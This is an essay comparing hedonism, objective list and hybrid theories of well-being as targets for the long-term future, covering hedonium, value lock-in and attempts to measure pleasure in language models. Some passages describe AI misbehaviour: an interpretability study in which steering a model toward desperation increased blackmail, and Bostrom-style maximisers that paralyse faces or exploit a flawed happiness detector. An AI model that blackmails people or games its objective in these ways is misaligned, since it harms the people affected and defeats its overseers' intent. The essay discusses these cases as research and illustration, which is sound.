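An objective list theory lists things that each make a life go better in their own way, and it doesn't have to say what else they have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still applies Aristotle's test for whether such a list is complete. If a life has everything on the list and something else would improve it, the list is missing an item.

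Perfectionists hold that everything good for people is good because it fulfils human nature, usually by developing characteristically human capacities. If reasoning and loving are part of human nature, then learning physics and raising a child benefit people by exercising those capacities. Prinzing argues in *Explanatory perfectionism* that this view is best understood as explaining why certain properties make things good for a person, a question that hedonism and objective lists leave open. Perfectionism therefore doesn't have to conflict with hedonism. A perfectionist who thought that only pleasure fulfils our nature would recommend the same future as a hedonist.

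Engineered minds are a serious problem for perfectionists. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that human nature becomes entirely malleable once technology is mature. If flourishing means fulfilling one's nature, a civilisation could then create beings whose nature is to feel bliss and do nothing else, and they would all flourish perfectly. A perfectionist could reply that human nature sets the standard for everybody, but a bat isn't badly off because it can't read, and it is hard to see why a blissful being that was never human should be badly off because it has no friends.

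Hybrid theories combine the list with the person's own attitudes. In *Hybrid Theories*, Woodard distinguishes them from lists that merely include pleasure. If pleasure and achievement are separate items on a list, either can improve a life without the other. On the usual hybrid view, something improves a life only if it is objectively good and the person engages with it in the right way. Shelly Kagan requires the person to take pleasure in it, while Joseph Raz requires them to pursue it successfully. Richard Kraut, who holds a similar view, imagines a man who hires a crew and trucks to knock down as many icicles as he can before they melt. His success does him no good, because knocking down icicles isn't worthwhile.

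The enjoyment doesn't have to come at the same time as the good. Robert Adams's example is a woman who swims the English Channel, cold and anxious for most of the way, and savours the swim afterwards. Adams and Kagan both find it hard to say how long the delay can be. The example also suggests why a hybrid theorist wouldn't be satisfied with billions of copies of the moment of pride, since there is no achievement to enjoy if nobody has swum.

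The main attraction of hybrid theories is that they avoid implying that opera is good for people who can't stand it. But Steven Wall and David Sobel think that many of them still give too little weight to the person's own attitudes. Chris Heathwood gives an example of this kind, in which a friend would be ecstatic at a Madonna concert but would only mildly enjoy hearing Miles Davis. Suppose a theory multiplies enjoyment by worth, so that Madonna scores 9 × 2 = 18 and Davis scores 3 × 10 = 30. The theory then implies that Davis would be the better treat for the friend, which seems wrong. If Madonna's worth were 4 instead, her score would be 36 and the theory would favour her concert. As Woodard says, the example counts against only some hybrid theories.

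### Utopias with more in them than pleasure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI writer who founded LessWrong, gives the most detailed account of a future based on flourishing. His *Fun Theory* offers what he calls a concrete theory of transhuman values. According to LessWrong's *Fun theory*, the aim is to keep curiosity and the love of learning alive in minds so powerful that they might otherwise run out of challenges and become unbearably bored.

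Yudkowsky's summary, *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), is advice for people who write about utopias, but it describes a fairly definite target. Removing drudgery should make room for better challenges instead of abolishing work. People should keep meeting new things, preferably ones that teach them something. They should grow smarter fast enough to make sense of their past experiences, but not so fast that they can't absorb their new intelligence. Their lives should have lasting consequences, which a series of brilliant video games wouldn't provide. They should run their own lives under stable rules that are the same for everyone, without vastly superior minds competing with them or arranging their days.

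Yudkowsky is less radical than Pearce about feelings. He notes that an unskilled torturer can produce more pain in thirty seconds than an expert lover can produce pleasure in thirty minutes. One remedy would abolish pain that destroys minds but leave small pains, such as that of a blister from a hot stove. Another would abolish all pain. Yudkowsky doesn't choose between them for the real world, but he recommends changing people's surroundings before their minds, and making small mental changes before large ones. Pearce's jump to a permanent +85 is about as large as a mental change could be.

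In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that leaving out one part of human values can ruin a future that gets everything else right. A mind without our dislike of repetition might replay its best experience until the end of time. A second mind, which cared about enjoyable feelings but not about what they refer to, could spend eternity feeling that it had made a discovery or found the perfect lover, without doing either. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. The first case resembles hedonium and the second resembles Nozick's experience machine, so a hedonist would regard both as successes and agree with Yudkowsky only about the third.

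*Deep Utopia* raises a difficulty for Yudkowsky's picture. Bostrom imagines a world where superintelligent machines have solved every practical problem and nothing requires human effort. Challenges in such a world seem a little fake, since a machine could always meet them faster. The Independent reports that Bostrom answers with "five rings of defence" against futility. The first is pleasure, and the others are the texture of experience (its beauty and depth), activities worth doing for their own sake, artificial purpose, and sociocultural entanglement.

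Artificial purpose comes from goals that people set themselves to have something to strive for. Nobody needs to climb Everest, but people still find meaning in it now that there are helicopters. Entanglement covers things that a machine can't do on someone's behalf. If a woman wants a scarf that her brother knitted, a better one made by a machine won't satisfy her. The last two layers therefore keep some effort necessary even when machines are better at everything, though probably not enough to give life the urgency it has now. Bostrom suggests that great beauty and intense pleasure could make up for a loss of meaning.

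Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that a civilisation could also engineer the feeling of meaning directly. People often describe a mystical vision or an MDMA trip as the most meaningful experience of their lives, and a brain could presumably have such experiences every day. For a hedonist, that would solve the problem. Anyone who still thinks the climber has something the person with engineered meaning lacks must believe the climb itself matters. They need an objective list or hybrid theory to explain why.

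Common-sense utopia, the future of a hundred billion free and happy people, is a looser target. Moorhouse and MacAskill connect it with a view they call easygoing liberalism, which holds that material abundance and individual freedom are basically enough, and that it hardly matters what people do with them. They doubt this. A society could be free and rich while treating conscious digital workers as property, or while banning the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural, much as most countries ban recreational drugs. The inhabitants might not notice anything wrong, especially if they had engineered themselves to be satisfied. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect that an excellent future seems close for the same reason that people expect a pay rise to make them happy for good. Each improvement resets people's expectations, so the ideal moves further away.

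### Happiness machines

Hedonism and objective list theory lead to the same judgments about nearly everything people do today, but to very different ones about the long-term future. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe happiness machines that feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy and never grow. On an objective list theory, a future filled with these machines would lose nearly all the value it could have had. Hedonism implies the same about a future of art and friendship.

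Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a reason for that agreement, besides the fact that friendship and knowledge are usually pleasant. Philosophers built each theory to fit roughly the same intuitions about ordinary cases. Curves that pass through the same few points can still diverge beyond them. The functions *x* and *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) are equal when *x* is 0, 1 or 2, but when *x* is 10, the first is 10 and the second is 730. Similarly, theories that agree about ordinary human lives could disagree widely about a galaxy of engineered minds.

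Pearce's scale gives a rough idea of how much is at stake. Suppose that people in common-sense utopia have an average mood of +8, minds living on gradients of bliss average +85, and hedonium stays at +100. Suppose also that hedonium produces ten times as much experience as the others from the same energy, because it uses none for thought. Equal resources then yield 8, 85 and 1,000 units of pleasure. By a hedonist's standards, a galaxy full of common-sense utopias would achieve 0.8% of the value it could have had as hedonium.

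That sounds like a wasteland, but it would be full of happy people. Moorhouse makes a similar point in a *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where he worries that measuring futures as fractions of the best one makes good ones seem hollow. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could still contain far more joy and freedom than humanity has enjoyed in its whole history. Someone who values flourishing couldn't take the same consolation in a galaxy of hedonium, because it would contain no knowledge or friendship.

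But an objective list theory doesn't automatically make hedonium a disaster, because most lists include pleasure. If the values of the items add up, and twice as much pleasure is always twice as good, then the 1,000 units of pleasure in hedonium could outweigh all the friendship and art in common-sense utopia. To reject hedonium, an objective list theorist has to limit how much value pleasure alone can contribute, or claim that the value of each good depends on the others.

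A thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy provides some support for a limit. A soul waiting to be born can have eighty years as a human, or live for as long as it likes as an oyster with very faint pleasures. If the human life is worth 100,000 units and the oyster enjoys 0.01 units a day, the oyster is ahead after about 27,000 years. Many people would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. John Stuart Mill, who wanted to remain a hedonist, explained such choices by saying that some pleasures are of higher quality, so no amount of animal pleasure equals the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. But if that pleasure is better because it is nobler and not because it is more pleasant, then something other than pleasantness makes it good, and Mill's view looks more like a theory of flourishing.

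### When goods multiply

Moorhouse and MacAskill's own model makes the goods depend on each other. They suggest that the value of the future may be roughly the product of separate factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity:

*V* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ

where each factor lies between 0 and 1. Happy and free clones would fall far short of the ideal for lack of diversity, and so would a wide variety of happy drones for lack of freedom. In MacAskill's collected edition of the essays, a footnote gives six scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. They average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. Raising the single bad score to 0.9 would lift the product to 0.64.

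Excellent futures are rare on this model. If a future's value is the product of five independent factors, such as the five qualities of a good use of resources, and each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average value is about 0.03. The median is about 0.009, the 75th percentile is 0.034, and the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48. If we treat 0.48 as the best that humanity could feasibly reach, fewer than 2 futures in 100 are at least half as good.

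On this model, maximising happiness alone looks very bad. If a civilisation perfects happiness and leaves the other four factors to chance, the expected value only doubles, to 0.06. In practice it would do worse than chance on the other factors, because autonomy and diversity use energy that could go into pleasure. With happiness at 1 and the other factors at 0.01, the future is worth one hundred-millionth of the maximum. A society that scored 0.8 on all five would get 0.33. The model also implies that a civilisation should usually work on whatever it does worst. If happiness is at 0.9 and autonomy at 0.1, adding 0.05 to happiness improves the future by less than 6%, while adding 0.05 to autonomy improves it by half.

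A hedonist has no reason to accept this. She values autonomy and diversity only as ways of producing pleasure, and would drop them if they stopped producing it. Making autonomy a separate factor in the model means assuming that a blissful world without it is worth nothing, which she denies. She could multiply different factors instead, such as the number of galaxies a civilisation reaches, the share of their resources it devotes to pleasure, and the pleasure it gets from each unit. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves describe total utilitarianism as multiplicative, since it can assign almost no value to an enormous civilisation of the wrong kind of beings. The model shows how easily a future can go wrong if several things must go right together, but we can't use it to work out what those things are.

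The assumption that the factors are independent is also doubtful, even for people who agree on the list. A society wise enough to protect autonomy would probably protect friendship too. If all five factors always took the same value, the average product would be 1/6 instead of 1/32, and about 13% of futures would be at least half as good as the best. The truth is presumably in between, so the figure of 2 in 100 is probably too pessimistic.

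### Three futures on three theories

The table below compares hedonium, gradients of bliss and common-sense utopia, each with the same matter and energy. Their pleasure scores are 1,000, 85 and 8. The table also scores knowledge, friendship, autonomy and achievement out of 10. Hedonium gets 0 on all four and common-sense utopia gets 9. Gradients of bliss get 8, because designers have chosen everyone's range of feeling in advance and nobody can grieve in the ordinary way. The hybrid view multiplies pleasure by the average of the other four scores. The objective list adds all five scores, capping pleasure at 10. All the numbers are illustrative, and totals can't be compared across columns.

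| Future | Hedonism | Hybrid view | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonium | 1,000: all the energy goes into bliss | 0: the bliss isn't enjoyment of anything good | 10: full marks for pleasure and none for anything else |
| Gradients of bliss | 85: every moment is wonderful, but thinking uses most of the energy | 680: people greatly enjoy real friendships and achievements | 42: full marks for pleasure and high marks elsewhere |
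| Common-sense utopia | 8: people are happy, but only on a human scale | 72: the goods are real, but people enjoy them less intensely | 44: slightly less pleasure and slightly more of the rest |

Gradients of bliss rank second of the three futures on hedonism and on the objective list, and first on the hybrid view. Their worst result, 8.5% of the best score on hedonism, is also better than the worst results for common-sense utopia (0.8%) and hedonium (zero). Someone who cares about both pleasure and flourishing, but isn't sure how to combine them, has a good reason to like Pearce's proposal even if she rejects his philosophy.

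The ranking depends heavily on two choices in the scoring. The first is the limit on pleasure. Without it, hedonium scores 1,000 on the objective list, gradients of bliss 117 and common-sense utopia 44. The second is the hybrid view's requirement that pleasure be in something worthwhile, and the hybrid scores are almost as sensitive to it. Brad Hooker has argued that pleasure can improve a life without meeting this requirement. In his example, Ajay, who already pursues worthwhile goals with some success, discovers a drink he can savour every night before bed. It seems obvious that Ajay is now a little better off.

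Woodard describes a looser kind of hybrid theory that allows for this, in which enjoyment and objective goods each have some value alone and more together. One such theory adds pleasure, the average of the other goods, and the product of the two. Gradients of bliss then scores 85 + 8 + 680 = 773 and common-sense utopia scores 89, but hedonium again scores highest, at 1,000. A theory that gives Ajay's drink a little value and sets no limit on how much pleasure can contribute may therefore favor the galaxy of bliss.

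Kagan suggests in reply that sensory pleasure may always be enjoyment of the goodness of one's own body. Ajay's drink would then meet both conditions, but hedonium has no body to enjoy, so its pleasure would still have no value. This reply doesn't help with someone who loves counting grains of sand. Kagan could say that this person's pleasure doesn't benefit him, which is hard to believe, though perhaps no harder than what a hedonist has to believe about the butterflies.

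### What hedonists can say against flourishing

Hedonists often complain that the list looks arbitrary because it contains friendship and knowledge but not, say, tidiness. Perfectionists can explain the choice only by relying on a human nature that engineers could rewrite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that every theory of well-being ultimately rests on reflective judgement, including hedonism, which is a list with one item. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks hedonism needs no intuitions, but it is less effective against Sinhababu, who thinks that introspection supports pleasure and nothing supports the other items.

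The list can also look parochial. Yudkowsky himself regards the human craving for novelty as an accident of evolution, and expects that most possible goal-seeking machines would explore for a while and then repeat the best option they had found. A hedonist could call it foolish to devote galaxies to an accident. Yudkowsky answers that every standard for improving the future exists in human brains, including the wish to be open-minded about alien minds. He expects that letting go of those standards would lead to a universe of paperclips rather than something strange and wonderful.

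That is a good answer to someone who thinks the future will turn out well if we leave it alone. But hedonists have a standard too, and theirs is less peculiar to humans. A pig presumably minds pain much as we do, but it has no interest in a steady supply of intellectual challenges. People who aren't hedonists also disagree about how human the future should be. Moorhouse expects that, once the obvious catastrophes are avoided, those who think a great future must keep recognisably human values will disagree profoundly with those who think it must be radically different from humanity today.

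The most practical objection is that nobody has said how much each good is worth. The forum essay *A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom* scores a nearly painless but meaningless future at 0.41, which is 29% below the 0.58 it gives a world like ours. The essay's conclusion depends almost entirely on how the goods are weighted, which nobody knows how to measure. Giving meaning a weight of 0.8 widens the gap to roughly 60%, but giving happiness a weight of 0.9 instead raises the painless future's score to 0.86.

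People manage to weigh different goods in their own lives, for example when they consider a highly paid job far from friends and family. Hedonists also face unsettled weights, since they must compare pleasure with pain and intensity with duration. But a civilisation that has permanently fixed its weights can't undo a mistake the way a person who misjudges a job offer can move back. A longer list of goods also makes the target harder to write down, while hedonists can at least hope that theirs is short. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* defines the term as the claim that a machine would need a large amount of information about what to value in order to act well without further human guidance.

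Advocates of flourishing can't avoid the problems of a permanent goal by adding more goods to it. A list of five goods, fixed for ever, is still a single target, and Aristotle's test is demanding. Suppose that value is the product of several goods and that the list leaves out a sixth. If the civilisation leaves the sixth good to chance, it loses half the expected value, and if it sacrifices that good to produce more of the other five, it could lose nearly all the value, as the maker of hedonium does. The multiplicative model is therefore as much an argument against fixing a list as against hedonium.

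Yudkowsky remarks that Benjamin Franklin would be horrified by some of the ways our world has improved. If Franklin had fixed a list of goods for all time, it would probably have kept those improvements out. MacAskill thinks we should assume we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake.

One possible defence is that autonomy is already on the list, so people would remain free to reconsider the goal. But if they can use that freedom to add or remove items, the goal isn't permanent. If they can't, they have less autonomy than the goal was supposed to give them.

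## Specifying happiness precisely enough to pursue it

A hedonist has to define only one quantity, pleasure, and there is some reason from physics to hope that the definition will be short. Heat behaves in complicated ways in engines and storms, but the temperature of a gas turned out to depend in a simple way on the average energy of its moving particles. Pleasure might likewise have a simple definition, even if the human brain produces it in complicated ways. If so, a page could be enough to specify the hedonist's goal, which few people expect of human values as a whole.

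A machine that maximises pleasure needs answers to five questions: what pleasure is, which physical systems have it, how to place it on a scale with a true zero, how to compare it between minds, and how much of it makes up for a given amount of pain. A philosopher can leave some of these open and still be a hedonist, but *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) quotes a warning to ethicists that "there can be no vagueness in the programming of a machine".

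### A feeling or an attitude?

On felt-quality theories, experiences are pleasant because they share a felt quality, often called hedonic tone. But a hot bath, a good joke and the last step of a proof don't seem to feel alike. On attitude theories, they are all pleasures because the person likes them or wants them for their own sake, so they need not feel alike.

But if liking is all that matters, whether a sensation is a pleasure doesn't depend on how it feels. A man might like the sensation everyone else calls agony and dislike the one they call ecstasy. An attitude theorist seems to have to count his agony as pleasure. She could answer that real liking always has a pleasant feel of its own, but then all pleasures have a feeling in common, and she loses her main objection to the other theory.

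A doctor can ignore this dispute, since patients nearly always dislike what feels bad, but it matters a great deal to someone designing minds. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that language agents, which are programs that use a language model to make plans and act on them, probably have no pleasure if felt-quality theories are correct, but may have some if attitude theories are. The paper also cites the observation that most philosophers of well-being favour attitude theories of sensory pleasure. A civilisation that followed the majority could therefore fill the galaxy with minds that have the attitudes these theories require but feel nothing.

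Philosophers also disagree about what a pleasant state does. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes evaluativists, who think pleasure represents something as good, and imperativists, who think it is a kind of command. On one imperativist view, the command is about the experience itself, roughly "more of me!" The simplest hedonium would then be a state that does nothing except command its own continuation. An evaluativist would deny that this state is pleasant, because it doesn't represent anything as good.

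### Finding the zero

People's choices show which experiences they prefer, and their choices between gambles show by how much, but neither shows which experiences are good. Moving people's moods into Pearce's higher range could leave their choices unchanged, so an observer who saw only those choices couldn't tell a population in bliss from one that was often miserable.

For a maximiser, whether a project is wonderful or terrible can depend on where zero lies on the happiness scale. Suppose we use choices to score three kinds of mind, and they get 3, 5 and 7. Making a trillion copies of the first mind is a great good if the true zero is at 2, but it creates a trillion suffering minds if the true zero is at 4.

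One way to look for the zero point of pleasure is to offer someone a bundle of experiences with or without an extra one. If she prefers the bundle with the extra experience, that experience presumably lies above zero. But she might turn down an extra hour of mildly pleasant television because she thinks it a waste of her evening. The method finds the point where she stops wanting more, which is the zero point of pleasure only if pleasure consists in what she wants.

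Comparing minds is harder still, because each mind's scale could have a different unit. Suppose that the same energy can run a thousand small minds or ten large ones, and that every mind is at 10 on its own scale. If the units are equal, the small minds have 10,000 units of pleasure in total and the large ones have 100. If one unit for a large mind is worth a thousand for a small one, the large minds have the equivalent of 100,000, ten times as much as the small ones. No choice that any of these minds makes would reveal the conversion rate. Humans can roughly compare their feelings because they have similar brains and wince at similar things, but engineers working on new kinds of mind couldn't rely on those similarities.

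Facts about the brain may not answer the last of the five questions, how to weigh pleasure against pain. Williams notes that neuroscientists haven't settled whether pleasure and displeasure are two ends of one dimension or two separate dimensions. If they are separate, a scan could show how much of each a person feels without showing how much pleasure makes up for a given amount of pain.

Someone would have to choose the exchange rate between happiness and suffering, and people disagree about it. In the conversation with Raal, Pearce cites Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the torment of one child in a basement. He regards the citizens who accept this as classical utilitarians in effect, and he would walk away. A civilisation that fixed the rate would have decided in advance whether to build cities like Omelas and how many to build.

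### Armstrong's semantic problem

The simplest candidate for hedonium is a short computer program that sets a variable called "My_happiness" to the highest possible value and prints "I have ultimate happiness!" for as long as the power lasts. Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, asks what would happen if the English words "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings. The program would be the same, but by its own description the happiest possible universe would have become the most miserable one. Changing what words mean can't turn bliss into agony, so the program was never happy.

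The example is silly, but Armstrong thinks more elaborate programs can fail in the same way. He imagines a brain that forms by chance and happens to go through the same states as Napoleon's. He argues that Napoleon, and artificial versions of him that interact with a real or virtual world, have thoughts about battles because their symbols correspond to things around them, and they can make predictions and learn from the results. The chance brain's symbols correspond to nothing, and we read them as being about Waterloo only because we know about Napoleon.

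Armstrong suggests several signs that a program's symbols mean what their labels suggest. The program should make reasonable predictions. Its symbols should relate to each other in a pattern so rich that only one interpretation is sensible. And it should have features that its programmers didn't deliberately put in. A program in which a box labelled "nostalgia" triggers a box labelled "childhood conversation" fails any useful test, because someone could change the labels and make the program about something unrelated.

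These requirements make happy minds bigger. If the blissful experience includes the memory of an earlier joy, the program has to store and retrieve memories, since a pointer to a memory kept elsewhere could just as well point to something else. If the experience includes looking forward to more happiness, the program has to form expectations that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A loop that replays one moment across the galaxy can't do that, because its expectation comes out the same way every time. Armstrong ends up with a large population of varied agents who explore, choose and learn, and who are also extremely happy. He probably wouldn't object to that future, but he doubts "hedonium" is a good name for it.

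The argument has a gap, because feeling good may not require thoughts about anything. A mouse can presumably enjoy sugar without expecting anything or remembering its past. If simple animals can be as happy as people, Armstrong's requirements may only limit how much pleasure a civilisation can produce from a given amount of matter. The brain formed by chance also goes through everything that Napoleon's brain goes through, so it may feel the same, even though it is wrong about where it is.

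How much the argument should worry a hedonist therefore depends on her theory of pleasure. If she thinks pleasure is a raw feeling, it doesn't need to refer to anything, and swapping labels can't affect it. If she thinks a state is pleasure because of its role in a mind, she has to say how much of a mind that role requires, and a small enough program may contain no state that plays it.

### Could a computer feel bliss?

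Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it causes, whatever the mind is made of. On this view, pain is the state that injury typically produces and that makes a creature protect itself and want relief. If a computer had a state that played the same role in the same kind of mind, it would be in pain. Most visions of hedonium assume something like this, because they involve running blissful minds on extremely efficient computers.

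Pearce thinks those computers would feel nothing, or at least that no single subject in them would feel anything. He starts from the binding problem, the question of how 86 billion neurons produce one subject who sees a whole scene. Exchanging signals is evidently not enough to produce such a subject. He points out that 330 million Americans are conscious and communicate with each other, but almost nobody thinks the United States is itself conscious. The gut has some 500 million neurons, and nobody thinks it contains a conscious subject either.

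Pearce proposes that experience is the basic stuff of the physical world, and that quantum superpositions, in which a system is in several states at once, bind tiny experiences together in the brain. Classical computers work only if superpositions break down almost immediately, so that each bit is definitely a one or a zero. He concludes that this breakdown, which makes digital computing possible, also prevents digital computers from ever supporting a unified mind.

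Pearce admits to Raal that this is controversial, since the brain seems too warm and wet for superpositions to last long enough to matter. A functionalist can also accept his examples but reject his conclusion. Americans exchange messages, but they aren't organised like the parts of a brain, so the country doesn't carry out the same function. Pearce describes patients in whom binding partly fails. Some can see only one object at a time, and others see a lion in one place and then another but never see it move. These failures affect what people can do, which suggests that binding has a function, and a functionalist will ask why a computer couldn't perform it. Pearce would answer that a computer can track a moving lion without any experience of it, and neither side has an experiment that the other would accept.

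Getting this wrong could make the whole project worthless. *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* describes a case in which God announces that you will turn into a zombie in 24 hours. A philosophical zombie behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. In compensation, you will live for 900 years and become fabulously rich. The riches seem worthless, because a zombie's life can't be good or bad for the zombie. If Pearce is right, a galaxy of digital hedonium would have no experiences either, and a hedonist would have to value it at zero.

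Someone who maximises expected pleasure might also be unable to choose the safer option. Suppose digital minds would produce 1,000 units of pleasure per unit of energy if functionalism is true and none if it is false, while living brains would produce 1 unit in either case. She should choose digital minds if she thinks functionalism has more than a 0.1% chance of being true. At 1%, she would expect 10 units from digital minds and 1 from brains, so she would fill the universe with computers even though she was 99% sure they felt nothing.

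Even if Pearce is right about computers, his theory doesn't tell us how to build hedonium. When Raal asked whether hedonium would need binding too, Pearce replied that nobody knows what pure hedonium is. A universe of separate specks of pleasure would differ greatly from one of large, unified minds in bliss, and he thinks we would have to solve the binding problem to know which we were making.

### Measuring pleasure in machines

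In humans, researchers can compare brain activity with what the person reports. A good measure would also have to work on people it wasn't calibrated on, and track enjoyment rather than craving. Williams notes that the two depend on different brain networks. Recent studies of language models have no brain activity to measure and no trustworthy self-reports.

Ren, Li, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), in a paper also called *AI Wellbeing*, studied 56 models. They gave each model pairs of conversations, laid out as though it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier or less sad. They then fitted a statistical model in which each experience has an average value *μ* and a spread *σ*. The probability that a language model chooses experience A over experience B is

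*P*(A over B) = Φ((*μ*ₐ − *μ*ᵦ) / √(*σ*ₐ² + *σ*ᵦ²))

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* page gives positive personal reflection a score of +2.30 and coding +0.70. If both had a spread of 1, a language model would choose the first about 87% of the time. Attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules scored −1.63, the lowest on the list.

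The choices were fairly consistent, and more so in larger models. Ren and colleagues also asked the models to rate their happiness from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the correlation between the ratings and the choices averaged 0.47, so one accounted for about 22% of the variation in the other. In twelve models whose internal workings could be inspected, a simple readout of the model's activity predicted its choices 82.9% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the statistical model. Models that could end a conversation tended to end low-scoring conversations more often, though this effect was much stronger in some models than in others.

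The evidence doesn't establish that models try to end conversations "that make them miserable", as Fortune (2026) reported, and Ren and colleagues don't claim that the models are conscious. Williams suggests that a model could have learned that some topics are inappropriate, which could explain both why it ends those conversations and why it reports that they made it sad. Asking a model which experience made it happier assumes that it can be happy, which may prompt it to play a character who can. The researchers also didn't alter the internal signal to see whether the model's behaviour would change.

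Two other studies did make changes of that kind. In the first, as Williams describes it, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read stories about characters feeling 171 different emotions and recorded the activity that went with each. The main dimension along which these patterns varied correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to use blackmail. But strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely, so pleasantness didn't drive the behaviour. The model also used the same patterns for its own supposed emotions, the user's and those of fictional characters, as one would expect of a system that understands emotions, whether or not it has any.

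In the second study, Han and colleagues trained a small model to navigate a maze where some tiles gave rewards and others penalties. They found a dimension of the model's activity that ran from penalty to reward and also tracked whether the model was getting maths problems right. Pushing activity towards the penalty end made the model express self-doubt, recheck its reasoning and refuse more requests. This looks a little like unhappiness. Williams's alternative explanation is that the model is tracking how well it is doing, which a calm chess player can do without feeling much.

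*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of measurement. It reports that 25 models contain a "pain direction" that responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work. It proposes checking whether several measures agree, and whether the supposed state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. Animal research suggests another check. Researchers teach an animal that one signal means food and another means punishment, then give it a signal halfway between the two. Animals in a bad mood tend to expect the punishment. According to Williams, none of the three studies tested for this kind of bias.

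Passing all these tests would show that a model has a state that works like pleasure, but only a functionalist about consciousness could conclude from this that the state feels good. David Reinstein (2026), in *The "talker–feeler gap"*, adds that the part of a system that produces its reports may have no access to the part that feels, if there is one. A model could then sincerely describe itself as content while something in it suffered, and asking it more questions wouldn't reveal the suffering.

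### Maximising the wrong thing

A measure of happiness can be accurate enough for research but still be a bad goal to maximize. Suppose a detector scores a million possible minds. It correctly gives all but one of them scores between 0 and 100, but gives 1,000 to the remaining mind, which feels nothing. Researchers who check a thousand minds at random have a 0.1% chance of finding the mistake. A machine that searches for the highest score will always select that mind and then make copies of it across the galaxy.

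In a simpler example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a machine with the goal of making people smile could paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If its makers change the goal to making people happy, it could put electrodes in their brains. Muehlhauser and Helm show that more scientific definitions have the same problem. According to the neuroscience they cite, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to sensations. A machine that maximised this gloss in humans could rewire everyone to be ecstatic while lying motionless on the ground. If the definition covered any reward signal, including those in computers, the machine could build trillions of tiny minds and set each one's signal to the highest number it could hold.

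A hedonist might not mind the people on the ground, if they really are ecstatic. But the tiny minds should worry her, because a high number in a reward register may involve no more pleasure than Armstrong's variable does. Even if she values only pleasure, she can object that the machine has failed to produce it.

Ren and colleagues have tried maximising their measure on a small scale, using an automatic search to find inputs that models preferred as strongly as possible, which they call euphorics. One text euphoric describes sunlight through leaves, fresh bread and the company of friends. The image euphorics look like random noise to a human, but they also raised the models' happiness ratings and made their answers more cheerful. The Center for AI Safety takes this as evidence that the different measures reflect one underlying thing. But the search may instead have found inputs that make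 a model produce positive words and choices of every kind. Nobody can tell by looking at the noise whether it makes the model extremely happy or exploits a flaw in the test. A civilisation that made happiness its goal would face the same question about whatever it created to achieve it, on a far larger scale.

### The odds of getting everything right

Suppose, as an illustration, that the five questions are independent and that a civilisation has a 0.8 chance of answering each correctly. Its chance of getting all five right would be 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. To have a 90% chance overall, it would need to be about 98% sure of each answer, and nobody is that sure of any of them now.

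The questions aren't independent. Someone who understood what pleasure is would probably also know which systems have it, and if the five answers were either all right or all wrong, the chance of success would be 0.8. Some mistakes are also worse than others. A civilisation that slightly overrated pleasure relative to pain might still achieve most of the value it hoped for, while one that was wrong about digital minds could achieve none of it.

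A better reply is that the first attempt doesn't have to be right. Suppose a civilisation reviews its specification every thousand years, and each review has an even chance of finding and fixing whatever is wrong. After three reviews, the chance that the specification is still faulty would fall from 67% to about 8%. Most complicated projects succeed in roughly this way, and a hedonist who could still revise the specification could reasonably be hopeful.

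She loses this hope if she makes the specification permanent. Marvin Minsky warned in 1984, in a passage that Muehlhauser and Helm quote, that people who let powerful servants choose the means to a goal may discover too late that the servants have misunderstood it. She could make only the word "pleasure" permanent and let later generations improve the definition. But if a machine maximises the current definition, any improvement would score as a loss, because it would direct resources away from what now scores highest. And if people can overrule the machine and redefine pleasure as they learn more, they might decide that it includes only the enjoyment of something worthwhile, the view she wanted to rule out for good.

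## Preserving a goal for millions of years

A civilisation that settled on a permanent definition of pleasure would still have to ensure that whoever is in charge a million years later pursues it. The precedents are discouraging. Hitler's Reich, for example, was meant to last a thousand years and lasted twelve. But in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to preserve a detailed goal and pursue it competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They mostly leave aside whether anyone would choose to use it this way.

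### Why values have drifted so far

Rulers die, and their successors tend to have different ideas. Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Old age can't be the only cause of succession, though, since Anders Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

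Values also change between generations. Children don't simply inherit their parents' views, and written records preserve only a small part of what anyone thought. The Bible survives, for example, but we can't ask the people who wrote it what they would say about embryo screening.

Rulers also depend on people who don't fully share their aims, and many coups succeed because soldiers or officials join in or decline to stop them. New technology can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which suited hierarchies better than equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Finally, outsiders interfere. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853. Outsiders can also weaken a system without interfering. Caplan thinks Soviet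 party members lost faith in theirs partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

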